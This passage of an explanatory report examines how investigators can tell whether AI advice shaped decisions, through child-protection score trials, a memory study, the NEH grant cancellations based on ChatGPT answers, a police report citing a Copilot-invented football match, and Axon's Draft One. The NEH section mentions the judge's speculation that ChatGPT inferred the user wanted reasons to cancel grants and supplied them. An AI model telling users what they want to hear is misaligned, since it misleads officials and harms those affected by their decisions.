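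Seeing the score changed which families teams investigated, and children whose teams could see it had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm also fell, but the fall was small and only just statistically significant. An ordinary audit could easily have missed the score's influence on decisions. Teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so an auditor checking whether decisions matched scores might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

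Grimon and Mills also analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. When the score was available, the teams' notes focused more on matters it did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The score seems to have reduced the time teams spent searching through family history, which left more time for the current report. A score can influence a team in this way without the team following it, and that influence would be very hard to detect in a single case.

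The notes were useful but incomplete. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. In the rest, they may have looked at the score and forgotten to note it, or not looked at all. A system log of when the score appeared would help distinguish these cases, and it would have to include the cases where the system hid the score by design.

Withholding advice can harm the people who go without it. If the Colorado result is right, some children in the comparison group suffered injuries that the score might have helped to prevent. Nobody knew this when the trial began, and if the tool had been harmful, the other group would have been at risk instead. Withholding advice is harder to justify once there is good evidence that a tool works. Deliberately displaying wrong scores would be worse, and De-Arteaga and colleagues regard such a trial in child protection as unethical.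 They could study wrong scores only because the fault had already happened.

The method also needs many cases and gives only an average across them. As with the heart-risk scores, harm to a group is easier to establish than harm to one person, and the Colorado trial cannot show which children the score protected.

### Comparing similar cases

If nobody collected first answers or withheld advice, an investigator can still look for similar cases where the advice happened to differ. This doesn't interfere with anyone's work, and it is often the only option after a delayed failure.

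The simplest version compares decisions before and after a tool arrives, which is how De-Arteaga and colleagues got their figures of 58% and 71%. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that an independent evaluation made the same kind of comparison for 11 call workers who had handled many calls in both periods, and found no sign that the tool made their decisions more consistent. With only 11 people, the evaluation could have missed a modest effect. In any before-and-after comparison, a difference may also come from something else that changed, such as a new manager or a widely reported death.

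Another version compares cases on either side of a threshold. In Allegheny County, a family with a placement score of 17 is probably much like a family with an 18, but only the family with an 18 gets the "mandatory" label. If workers screened in many more families with an 18, the label would be the likely reason. Grimon and Mills point out that such designs measure an effect only at the cut-off. This comparison would not show how a score of 9 affected decisions. It would also measure the combined effect of the label and the need for a supervisor's approval, not the influence of the number alone.

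The hardest part is deciding whether two cases were similar. The county's records contain hundreds of facts about each family, but the worker also heard the caller's account, and a frightened neighbour and an angry former partner can describe the same facts very differently. If the records omit what made the worker act, the researcher will match cases that the worker would have treated differently. The main drawback of this approach is therefore doubt about the answer, which an organisation can reduce by keeping the material that was available to the worker.

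### What people can report about their own decisions

Social workers often discuss a case aloud, and a record of the discussion can show why they followed or disregarded a score, which logs lack. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their view, they said this was because the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

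A transcript like this is good evidence that people saw and discussed a score, and it preserves their reasons before anyone knows how the case will end. It is less reliable as evidence that the score changed the decision, because people can give reasons for a view they would have held without it. Such records are also hard to keep. The researchers must destroy the transcripts when their agreement with the county ends, and a delayed failure might come to light after that.

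Most decisions leave no transcript, so the investigator has to ask the person who made the decision. The most direct evidence on how well asking works is *The AI Memory Gap*, in which Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember which ideas came from a chatbot.

The 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, and three-quarters of them used AI tools several times a week or more. Each produced 40 ideas, five for each of eight problems, and used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For those items, they had to paste in the chatbot's text instead of typing their own, so the researchers knew the true source of every item.

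The memory test came an average of six days and five hours later. Participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them or with AI support, and how confident they were in each answer. Almost nobody had expected the test. When the researchers asked participants to guess the purpose of the second session, only 18 mentioned memory for their earlier work.

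| Who produced the idea and the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant wrote both | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot's idea, participant's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant's idea, chatbot's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot wrote both | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

People were most confused about whose idea was whose when they and the chatbot had shared the work, and they made mistakes in both directions. They claimed some of the chatbot's ideas as their own, and when they had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with about a third of their ideas. An employee who says "the AI told me to" may therefore be sincere but mistaken, and so may one who says she thought of it herself.

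Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. From the first row of the table to the second, accuracy about the idea falls by 55 percentage points, while confidence falls by five. Participants who had done everything themselves were about ten points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, that gap was less than one point and could have been chance. Participants also overestimated their overall performance, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

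Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that when people recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. These results may partly reflect the test, which showed the sentences but not the original ideas.

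When an interview takes place months after the event, an investigator should not treat a confident answer about where an idea came from as strong evidence, whether or not it credits the AI. Investigators do better to interview people early and compare their answers with the log. They should probably also get each person's account before showing them the log, since people may otherwise repeat what they have just read.

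The experiment is a limited guide to professional decisions. The ideas about ocean plastic had no consequences, and the participants were not experts defending a judgement to a colleague. A doctor choosing between two treatments has a particular patient to help her remember the decision, and she usually weighs a recommendation against her own view. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that tasks involving substantial personal reasoning may leave stronger memories. Participants also had no access to their old chats, which an employee might still have. But a doctor sees many similar patients and could confuse one case with another, so her error rate can't be estimated from this study.

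Participants had to remember where an idea came from, which is a fact about the past. An investigator who asks "would you have done the same without the AI?" is asking about something that never happened, so even a person with a perfect memory could only estimate the answer.

### What each record supports

Advice counts as adopted here if the person did what it recommended, even if she would have done the same thing anyway.

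| Record | Was the advice shown? | Was it adopted? | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with the text of the advice | Yes, if it includes the display | No evidence | No evidence |
| That log, linked to a decision record | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| First answer, advice and final answer | Yes | Yes | Good evidence for one decision, if the answer changed and nothing else explains it |
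| Logs from a trial that withheld advice at random | Yes | Yes | Strong evidence, but only on average |
| Records of similar cases with different advice | Yes | Yes | Evidence on average, if the cases were really alike |
| Discussion recorded at the time | Usually | Usually | Some evidence, from the reasons people gave |
| Interview months later | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence |

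The water company would record a first answer by adding a box to the work order, where the engineer enters the type of seal she has in mind before she asks the assistant. If she enters one type and then fits a different one that the assistant recommended, an investigator has good reason to think that the advice changed her decision. If the assistant recommends the type she entered, the investigator still does not know whether she would otherwise have checked the manual.

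## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's answers on file

The first answers and hidden scores in the last section existed because researchers were measuring influence. In 2025, US government staff saved an AI tool's answers because they were using them to compile a list. A court later relied on those answers to work out how the government had come to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the NEH's leaders on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created that January. Three weeks later, grantees began receiving cancellation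 letters. Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued in May, as did the Authors Guild and a group of grantees. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), by the federal judge who heard both cases, reconstructs these events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### From prompt to cancellation list

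NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

He then used ChatGPT because, McMahon found, he wanted to identify more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted short descriptions of the grants with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No."

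The question was so broad that it produced some odd results. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it would help people understand Roman history and law. It also answered "Yes" for a project about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for one in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature.

Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets with columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". ACLS (2026), which published a list of the plaintiffs' exhibits, adds that whenever the staff had flagged a grant as a DEI risk, he marked it as involving DEI.

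The court documents contain several totals, which count different things.

| Grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants from President Biden's term on a list Cavanaugh sent the NEH on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists "to cancel" |
| About 40 | Grants from Biden's term that DOGE spared |

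The figure of 1,057 is not a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers, because some grants apparently got the mark from the staff's ratings.

### What each exhibit establishes

Lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox and two NEH officials under oath between 23 and 30 January 2026. One official was Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman when the letters went out. The testimony filled gaps in the documents.

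| Step | Documents | What rests on testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rate the grants | Exhibits 4, 6 and 8: emails and the annotated spreadsheet | That the ratings were meant to identify grants to cancel |
| ChatGPT answers Fox's question | Exhibit 11: descriptions and answers | Why Fox used the tool, and that he did not define DEI |
| The answers enter DOGE's lists | Exhibit 12: the "DEI Rationale" column | That Fox and Cavanaugh read no grant applications |
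| McDonald sees the rationales | Exhibit 5: his email of 1 April | That he did not know ChatGPT had written them |
| DOGE settles the final list | Exhibit 32: grants "to cancel" and "to keep" | That Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's objections |
| Grantees learn the result | Exhibits 20 and 25: a letter, and Fox's report on delivery | Who typed McDonald's signature |

The link between ChatGPT's answers and the lists is unusually strong. Exhibit 11 has each description and ChatGPT's answer in the same row, and the same sentences reappear in the "DEI Rationale" column of later spreadsheets. Two people could independently reach the same verdict on a grant, but they are very unlikely to write the same sentences about hundreds of grants. At his deposition, McDonald agreed that Fox appeared to have copied the results across. The matching text shows how the advice relates to the decisions, which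 Janssen found missing from ordinary logs.

By contrast, an investigator who had only the letters would have had almost no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The version that McMahon reproduces refers to the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, but does not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

In his email, McDonald told Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component. This is the only documented challenge to ChatGPT's answers before the letters went out, and McDonald has said he did not know that the answers were ChatGPT's. He later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. A column showing the source of each rationale would have given him another reason to object, although DOGE might have ignored that too.

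The emails and the testimony could each be used to correct the other. McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but he had told Fox in an email that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding any of the projects, and McMahon believed the email. In a 31 March email, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the phrase was a tactic to speed things up. An investigator who had only the emails would probably have believed Fox's claim.

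### What the record lacked

McMahon and ACLS identify the tool only as ChatGPT, without the model version that an investigator would need to replay Fox's questions.

The exact prompt is slightly uncertain. The version that ACLS published ends with an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The judgment omits this sentence, and two of the answers it quotes contain the forbidden phrases. Fox may have added the sentence partway through, or ChatGPT may not have followed it. It is quite possible that ChatGPT didn't follow it, because one of the two answers is also nearly 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit.

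It would also help to know whether Fox asked his questions in one long conversation or in separate ones. McMahon speculated that ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is plausible only if the model had access to the earlier requests. If Fox opened a new conversation for each grant, the wording of the question is a more likely explanation, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity.

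Fox did not tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how the tool understood the term. The government also did not produce any note of a person checking ChatGPT's answers.

Some messages are also missing. ACLS (2026) alleged in March that McDonald and DOGE staff had conducted official business about the cuts on Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion switched on, and that this broke the Federal Records Act. McMahon did not find that it had. When the plaintiffs asked her to penalise the government for the lost messages, she assumed, without deciding, that officials should have kept them, and criticised how the government had preserved its records. But she refused the request because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep evidence out of the case.

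The contents of the lost messages are known mostly from testimony. Fox and Cavanaugh said they had used Signal for logistics and brief updates. Cavanaugh added that he had first forwarded some of those updates from his work email, so copies survive.

### Whether the answers made a difference

DOGE clearly adopted ChatGPT's answers. It is much less clear that the answers changed which grants it cancelled.

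Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to rule a grant out. But grants that got a "No" were still likely to be cancelled. Going by the approximate totals, DOGE cancelled about 420 grants without the DEI mark (1,477 − 1,057). If the 40 or so spared grants all lacked the mark too, only about 9% of unmarked grants survived (40 out of 460). The spared grants were largely for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington. A different answer from ChatGPT probably would not have saved most of the cancelled grants.

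McMahon wrote that DOGE had cancelled the 1,057 marked grants because of the DEI label "and that basis alone", but elsewhere she wrote that officials had flagged the grants uniformly because they dated from Biden's presidency. These findings are hard to reconcile as explanations of the cancellations. She did not have to choose between them, because she found both grounds unconstitutional.

The exhibits might allow a better estimate of ChatGPT's influence. The staff had rated the grants without ChatGPT's help, and Fox had begun his keyword search before he met the NEH's leaders. These resemble the first answers that researchers collect, although the staff did not make the final decision and a keyword search is a crude substitute for a judgement. If the staff rated a grant "not applicable" and Fox's search missed it, but ChatGPT answered "Yes", that answer may well have put the grant on the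 DEI list. An investigator could count those grants, but would still have to ask whether DOGE would have cancelled them anyway as Biden-era awards.

Lawyers asked Fox about a documentary on the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. He agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI, because it focused on "a singular race". His testimony does not show whether ChatGPT influenced his decision. He might have reached the same view in March 2025 without the tool, or he might have been defending, ten months later, a decision he had already made.

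### Whether the government could disown the answers

According to McMahon, the government argued in its brief that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each grant, and he called its answers an "intermediary step".

This argument is reasonable when an official consults a tool and then makes up his own mind. He should answer for his own reasons, which may differ from the tool's. If Fox had checked each answer against the description and rejected the bad ones, the sentences in the spreadsheet would be weak evidence of why he cancelled a particular grant.

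However, McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. If he did review some answers carefully, he had no notes to show it, which hurt the government.

Her main reason would have applied even if he had. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question, decided that any relation to DEI would count against a grant, and adopted the results. She held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it makes them part of its official actions. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief.

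Careful review might have saved the Roman laws grant, but the policy would still have been unlawful. McMahon held that the government could not cancel these grants for their perceived viewpoint, whether or not the label was accurate. In opposing the request for penalties, the government had also conceded that officials chose which grants to cancel because of their perceived relation to DEI, so it mattered little who had applied the label.

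The government's stronger arguments did not involve AI. A new administration may set its own priorities, and the government does not have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted both principles, but held that they did not let DOGE cancel existing awards on grounds that Congress had never enacted. The government also argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States, citing two 2025 Supreme Court emergency orders on cancelled grants. McMahon held that those orders did not reach constitutional claims or claims that officials had acted without legal authority. This is probably the part of the ruling most open to disagreement, since the Supreme Court was divided and the Authors Guild's side conceded that the orders appeared to bar another of its claims.

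In her judgment of 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that she ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from reallocating the money. The judgment could be appealed because it came from a trial court. ACLS's (2026) statement on the ruling mentions only an appeal by the plaintiffs, which concerns closed NEH offices and programmes. Oral argument in that appeal was scheduled for 29 May 2026.

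The ruling is only a limited guide for other organisations. It does not bind other courts, it applies constitutional rules that private companies mostly do not face, and it concerns officials who copied a tool's answers word for word. If the water company's engineer had read the assistant's answer, looked at the manual and then chosen the same seal, it would be much harder to tell whether she had acted on her own reasons or the assistant's.

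### How the spreadsheet became evidence

The government first produced 27 documents as the official record of the decision, all from the NEH. In December 2025, McMahon held that this record did not explain who had selected the grants or how. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to demand further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT for the first time. The plaintiffs published a selection on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the letters.

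The new evidence changed the result on one of the main claims. In a 2025 ruling, McMahon had temporarily halted the cancellations on free-speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Once she had the emails, spreadsheets and depositions, she ruled for the plaintiffs on that claim too.

Fox seems to have saved the answers because he needed a column of reasons for his lists. If he had read them on the screen and typed only "Yes" or "No", the plaintiffs would have had to rely on his chat history, if it still existed, and on his honesty. He did acknowledge under oath that he had used ChatGPT, whereas the police force in the next section at first denied using AI.

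The plaintiffs also had advantages that few people affected by a single decision have. The government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants at once, and three national associations and a writers' guild were prepared to fight for the documents. A scholar acting alone, who had lost one $60,000 fellowship and whose cancellation letter did not mention AI, could hardly have forced the government to search for the documents.

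## A police intelligence report that cited a match that never took place

The NEH plaintiffs could trace DOGE's reasons to ChatGPT because its answers were in the same spreadsheet as the grants. In England, West Midlands Police gave a safety panel a report containing a claim from an AI search, with nothing to show its source. The chief constable twice told MPs that AI had not produced the claim, then wrote to them to correct this.

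The report concerned a football match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 between the local club Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force expected protests and disorder, and recommended keeping Maccabi's supporters out. It made this case to the city's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel that advises the council on safety at sports grounds. It based much of the case on disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax.

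### The order of events

Most of the dates come from three documents. Guildford (2026) is a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, then the chief constable. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) set out the police inspectorate's preliminary findings for the home secretary. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is the report of the MPs who questioned Guildford. In the table, the gold commander is the officer who set the strategy for policing the match, and the silver commander is the officer who turned it into a plan.

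| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager uses Microsoft Copilot to research when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the silver commander |
| 17 September | The manager repeats the result at the gold commander's first planning meeting |
| 1 October | The force discusses the Amsterdam match with Dutch police by video |
| 7 October | The SAG meets and hears a police briefing |
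| 10 October | The gold commander sends the SAG's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The SAG decides to exclude Maccabi's supporters |
| 24 October | The SAG meets again and receives a written police report, which includes the false match |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away supporters |
| 1 December | Guildford denies to MPs that the false match came from an AI search |
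| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | He writes to them that the false match came from Copilot |

The SAG therefore decided on the ban eight days before it received the report containing the false match. The later meeting, which left the ban in place, still mattered because the prime minister had called the ban wrong and the SAG's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" using the new report.

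### How the origin came out

According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham, a London club, on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read this out to MPs on 1 December. In the UK Parliament transcript, he says that the two clubs have never met, and that West Ham beat Olympiacos of Greece on the date given in the report.

Guildford blamed "social media scraping" at the same hearing. The force also told The JC, a Jewish newspaper, that the claim came from "a simple internet search" without AI. On 6 January Guildford told MPs that the claim came from a Google search. A Guardian article in the AI Incident Database quotes him describing "one individual doing one Google search".

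He had also told the inspectorate that the force had not used AI for the report. But another interviewee told inspectors "in clear terms" that the error came from a Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning something the system had made up. Cooke does not identify the interviewee or say when the interview took place.

In a letter of 12 January, which The JC quotes, Guildford said he had "understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search. Three days later he added that he had learned about Copilot on 9 January, and that there had been two searches. The force's football officer had used Google, and the intelligence manager had used Copilot. Guildford may have been wrongly advised because someone asked only the football officer, who could honestly have answered "Google". None of the published documents confirms this.

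The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. However, it found that others in the force knew about the AI search by 6 January, and criticised him for not finding out. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody initially told him about it. According to the committee chair's statement in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force was still considering whether to allow AI at the time. Staff who use a tool without permission have an obvious reason to keep quiet about it, although there is no public evidence that this was the motive here.

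### Whether anyone used a Copilot log

Neither the inspectorate's letter nor the MPs' report settles this. Cooke drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, but the only evidence he cites that Copilot was used is the interviewee's account. The MPs saw further evidence in confidence, which may have included a log. Guildford gives an exact date for the search, but he could have taken it from the email the manager sent the same day.

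A log could well have existed. If the manager used a workplace version of Copilot with the usual settings, an entry from 5 September would have been kept for Microsoft's default 180 days, until early March 2026, two months after Guildford's second denial. Police Oracle (2026) reported in March that officers' use of Copilot was still temporarily suspended, so some of them had presumably had access to it at work. If the manager used a personal account, the force's log would have no record of it.

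The text of the question and answer would be more useful than the log entry alone, but neither has been made public. Mann thought that Maccabi had played a Ukrainian team on the day West Ham played Olympiacos. If so, Copilot might have invented the match or mentioned two real matches that the manager combined by mistake. The interviewee's description supports the explanation that Copilot invented it, but people often misremember what an AI system contributed, and the stored answer would show which happened.

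### How much the false match mattered

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. The first was the match against West Ham, and the other seven concerned Amsterdam.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
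| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
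| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The ban almost certainly did not depend on the false match. The reference to the match contained no allegation against Maccabi's supporters, and the SAG had already decided on the ban when it received the report. The commanders had known of the supposed match since September, when they were still planning to admit the supporters. According to Cooke, they changed their position after speaking to the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports.

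The error could have had an indirect effect. Mann told MPs that Maccabi's last match in England was actually against Chelsea, with 3,000 of its supporters present, and that London's police would have a report on it. If the force had known about that match, it might have asked for the report and formed a more balanced view. But it apparently didn't ask London's police about the West Ham match, so it might not have asked about the Chelsea match either.

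Copilot's other contributions could have mattered more than the nonexistent match. The Home Affairs Committee says confidential evidence indicates that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the AI material was in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The SAG's chair had asked for a clearer rationale because the proposal had met with "challenge". The commander replied, among other things, that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities.

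The committee does not specify which claims came from Copilot, and Cooke's letter, written a month earlier, does not link any of the Amsterdam errors to AI. Some of these errors have other possible explanations. Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that 5,000 officers had policed a match in Paris, while Guildford described the figure as a "professional assumption". Mann thought the figure of 500 to 600 fans came from adding about 400 people in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70.

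The public documents give no date for the Amsterdam query, so readers cannot tell whether the answer came early enough to help change the force's position in early October. If someone made the query after the chair asked for a clearer rationale, the answer could only have helped to justify a recommendation that the force already favoured. On 8 October, two days before the letter, the gold commander had asked the SAG to review whether away supporters should attend.

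The force also had reasons that did not depend on Copilot. It had high-confidence intelligence that some people in local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves", and it wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder involving Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023. Cooke found that the spoken briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate, apart from one discrepancy about burning flags, and that the briefing on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the letter. But he thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

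His main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already believes. This fits the Amsterdam errors, since most of them made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. If he is right, officers might have accepted similar claims from a newspaper or a colleague just as readily. Confirmation bias explains the West Ham error poorly, because the match did little to support a ban, and that error probably stayed in the report because nobody checked it.

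### The police watchdog's investigation

Guildford retired on 16 January 2026, and three days later the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced an investigation. According to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, the IOPC planned to examine how the force had obtained its information, what checks it had in place, and individual officers' record keeping, "or lack of" it.

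On 26 August the IOPC said it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including intelligence research, minutes, emails and messages. The announcement does not mention a Copilot log. The IOPC had told five people that it was investigating their conduct. It saw an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff might have committed gross misconduct, and was investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

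The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure the report was properly scrutinised. The IOPC will not decide whether anyone has a case to answer until its investigation ends. None of the allegations it described in August concerns record keeping, although it may still examine this.

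The IOPC also says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. But the SAG had first imposed the ban on 16 October, so the briefing could have underpinned only the decision to keep it.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct relating to its investigation* (2026), which MPs released on 1 September, is dated the same day as the announcement. The IOPC did not appear to have announced any outcome by early October.

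### How the claim lost its origin

The false match passed from Copilot to the intelligence manager, then into an email, the silver commander's plan, a spoken briefing and the report to the SAG. The report gave the SAG no reason to treat the match differently from what the Dutch police had said or what official reports contained.

A claim repeated in several documents can also look confirmed. Someone checking the report against the silver commander's plan and the record of the September meeting might have found the match in all three and concluded that the sources agreed, even though all three mentions would have come from the same search.

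The public documents do not show who left out that the claim came from Copilot. The manager's email may have mentioned Copilot, in which case someone left that out later, or the manager may never have mentioned it. The difference matters for deciding who was at fault and how to prevent another such error. A rule that staff must disclose AI searches would not help if the next person deleted the disclosure.

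A short note such as "Copilot, 5 September, not checked" would have shown each reader that the claim was unchecked AI output, as long as everyone who copied the claim also copied the note. The force already had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the report's material had not gone through it. The officer responsible for intelligence in the operation did not help prepare the report.

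The force also failed to preserve what people had told it. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the meeting, and accounts of it differ, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. The Copilot search is better documented, because it has a date and an email from the same day.

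The West Ham match attracted attention because anyone with a list of past matches could see that it had never taken place. The claims about Amsterdam were harder to check because the force had exaggerated real disorder there. MPs had to obtain confidential evidence to learn that Copilot had supplied some of those claims too.

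## Police reports drafted by AI and California's rule on keeping the first draft

Readers of the West Midlands report could not tell which claims had come from Copilot. A California rule in force since 1 January 2026 would help with this problem. When certain AI tools write the first draft of a police report, the agency must keep that draft for as long as it keeps the report.

The best-known of these tools is Draft One, made by Axon, an American company that also sells body cameras.

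### From body camera to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording. Axon's system receives the audio and transcribes it, and about five minutes later she can ask for a draft.
2. She selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether she made an arrest.
3. Draft One analyses the transcript and suggests details that may be missing. She can type or dictate answers and further notes.
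4. The AI turns the transcript and her notes into a narrative of up to 800 words. It writes as the officer ("I did this") and leaves bracketed gaps for facts that the audio did not supply.
5. She edits the draft and fills or deletes the gaps.
6. She types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and believes it accurately represents her recollection. Then she submits it, or pastes it into her department's own records system.

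Departments can adjust several safeguards. Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but departments can turn it on for both. They can also have the software insert absurd sentences that the officer must find and remove, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. Or they can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. That rule is a poor test of whether an officer checked the facts, because deleting or moving words counts as a change.

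Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and the officer may have to defend it in court long after the incident. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, says a defence lawyer may ask who wrote the narrative, what the software added and why the text differs from the footage. By then the officer may remember little beyond what the report contains.

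Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an error in Australia that an officer caught while testing Draft One on an old case. The tool wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats. In a live case, a court might have had to find out whether the officer or the software had reversed her words.

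### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

By July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, had examined police reports, emails, contracts, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Axon's Draft One kept neither the AI's first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window.

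At a recorded discussion, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether it was possible to see afterwards which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He answered that Axon did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon manager argued that nobody would require an officer using a word processor to save every draft. That is a fair point about an officer's own drafts, but EFF replied that a Draft One report combines the work of two parties, so the version Axon's software sends to the officer should count as a separate record.

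Axon kept some logs, which showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. EFF therefore slightly overstated the problem in claiming that there was "no meaningful way" to audit the product, since the logs could establish that an officer had used it for a particular report. They were much less useful for finding every report drafted with it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

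### Whether the required features already existed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025), seems to contradict EFF. The analysis, dated 16 July, includes a statement that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that police would only have to adjust the settings.

This claim comes from a letter by the California Public Defenders Association, the bill's sponsor, which the committee's staff quoted under the arguments in support. California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the September version, repeats the quotation.

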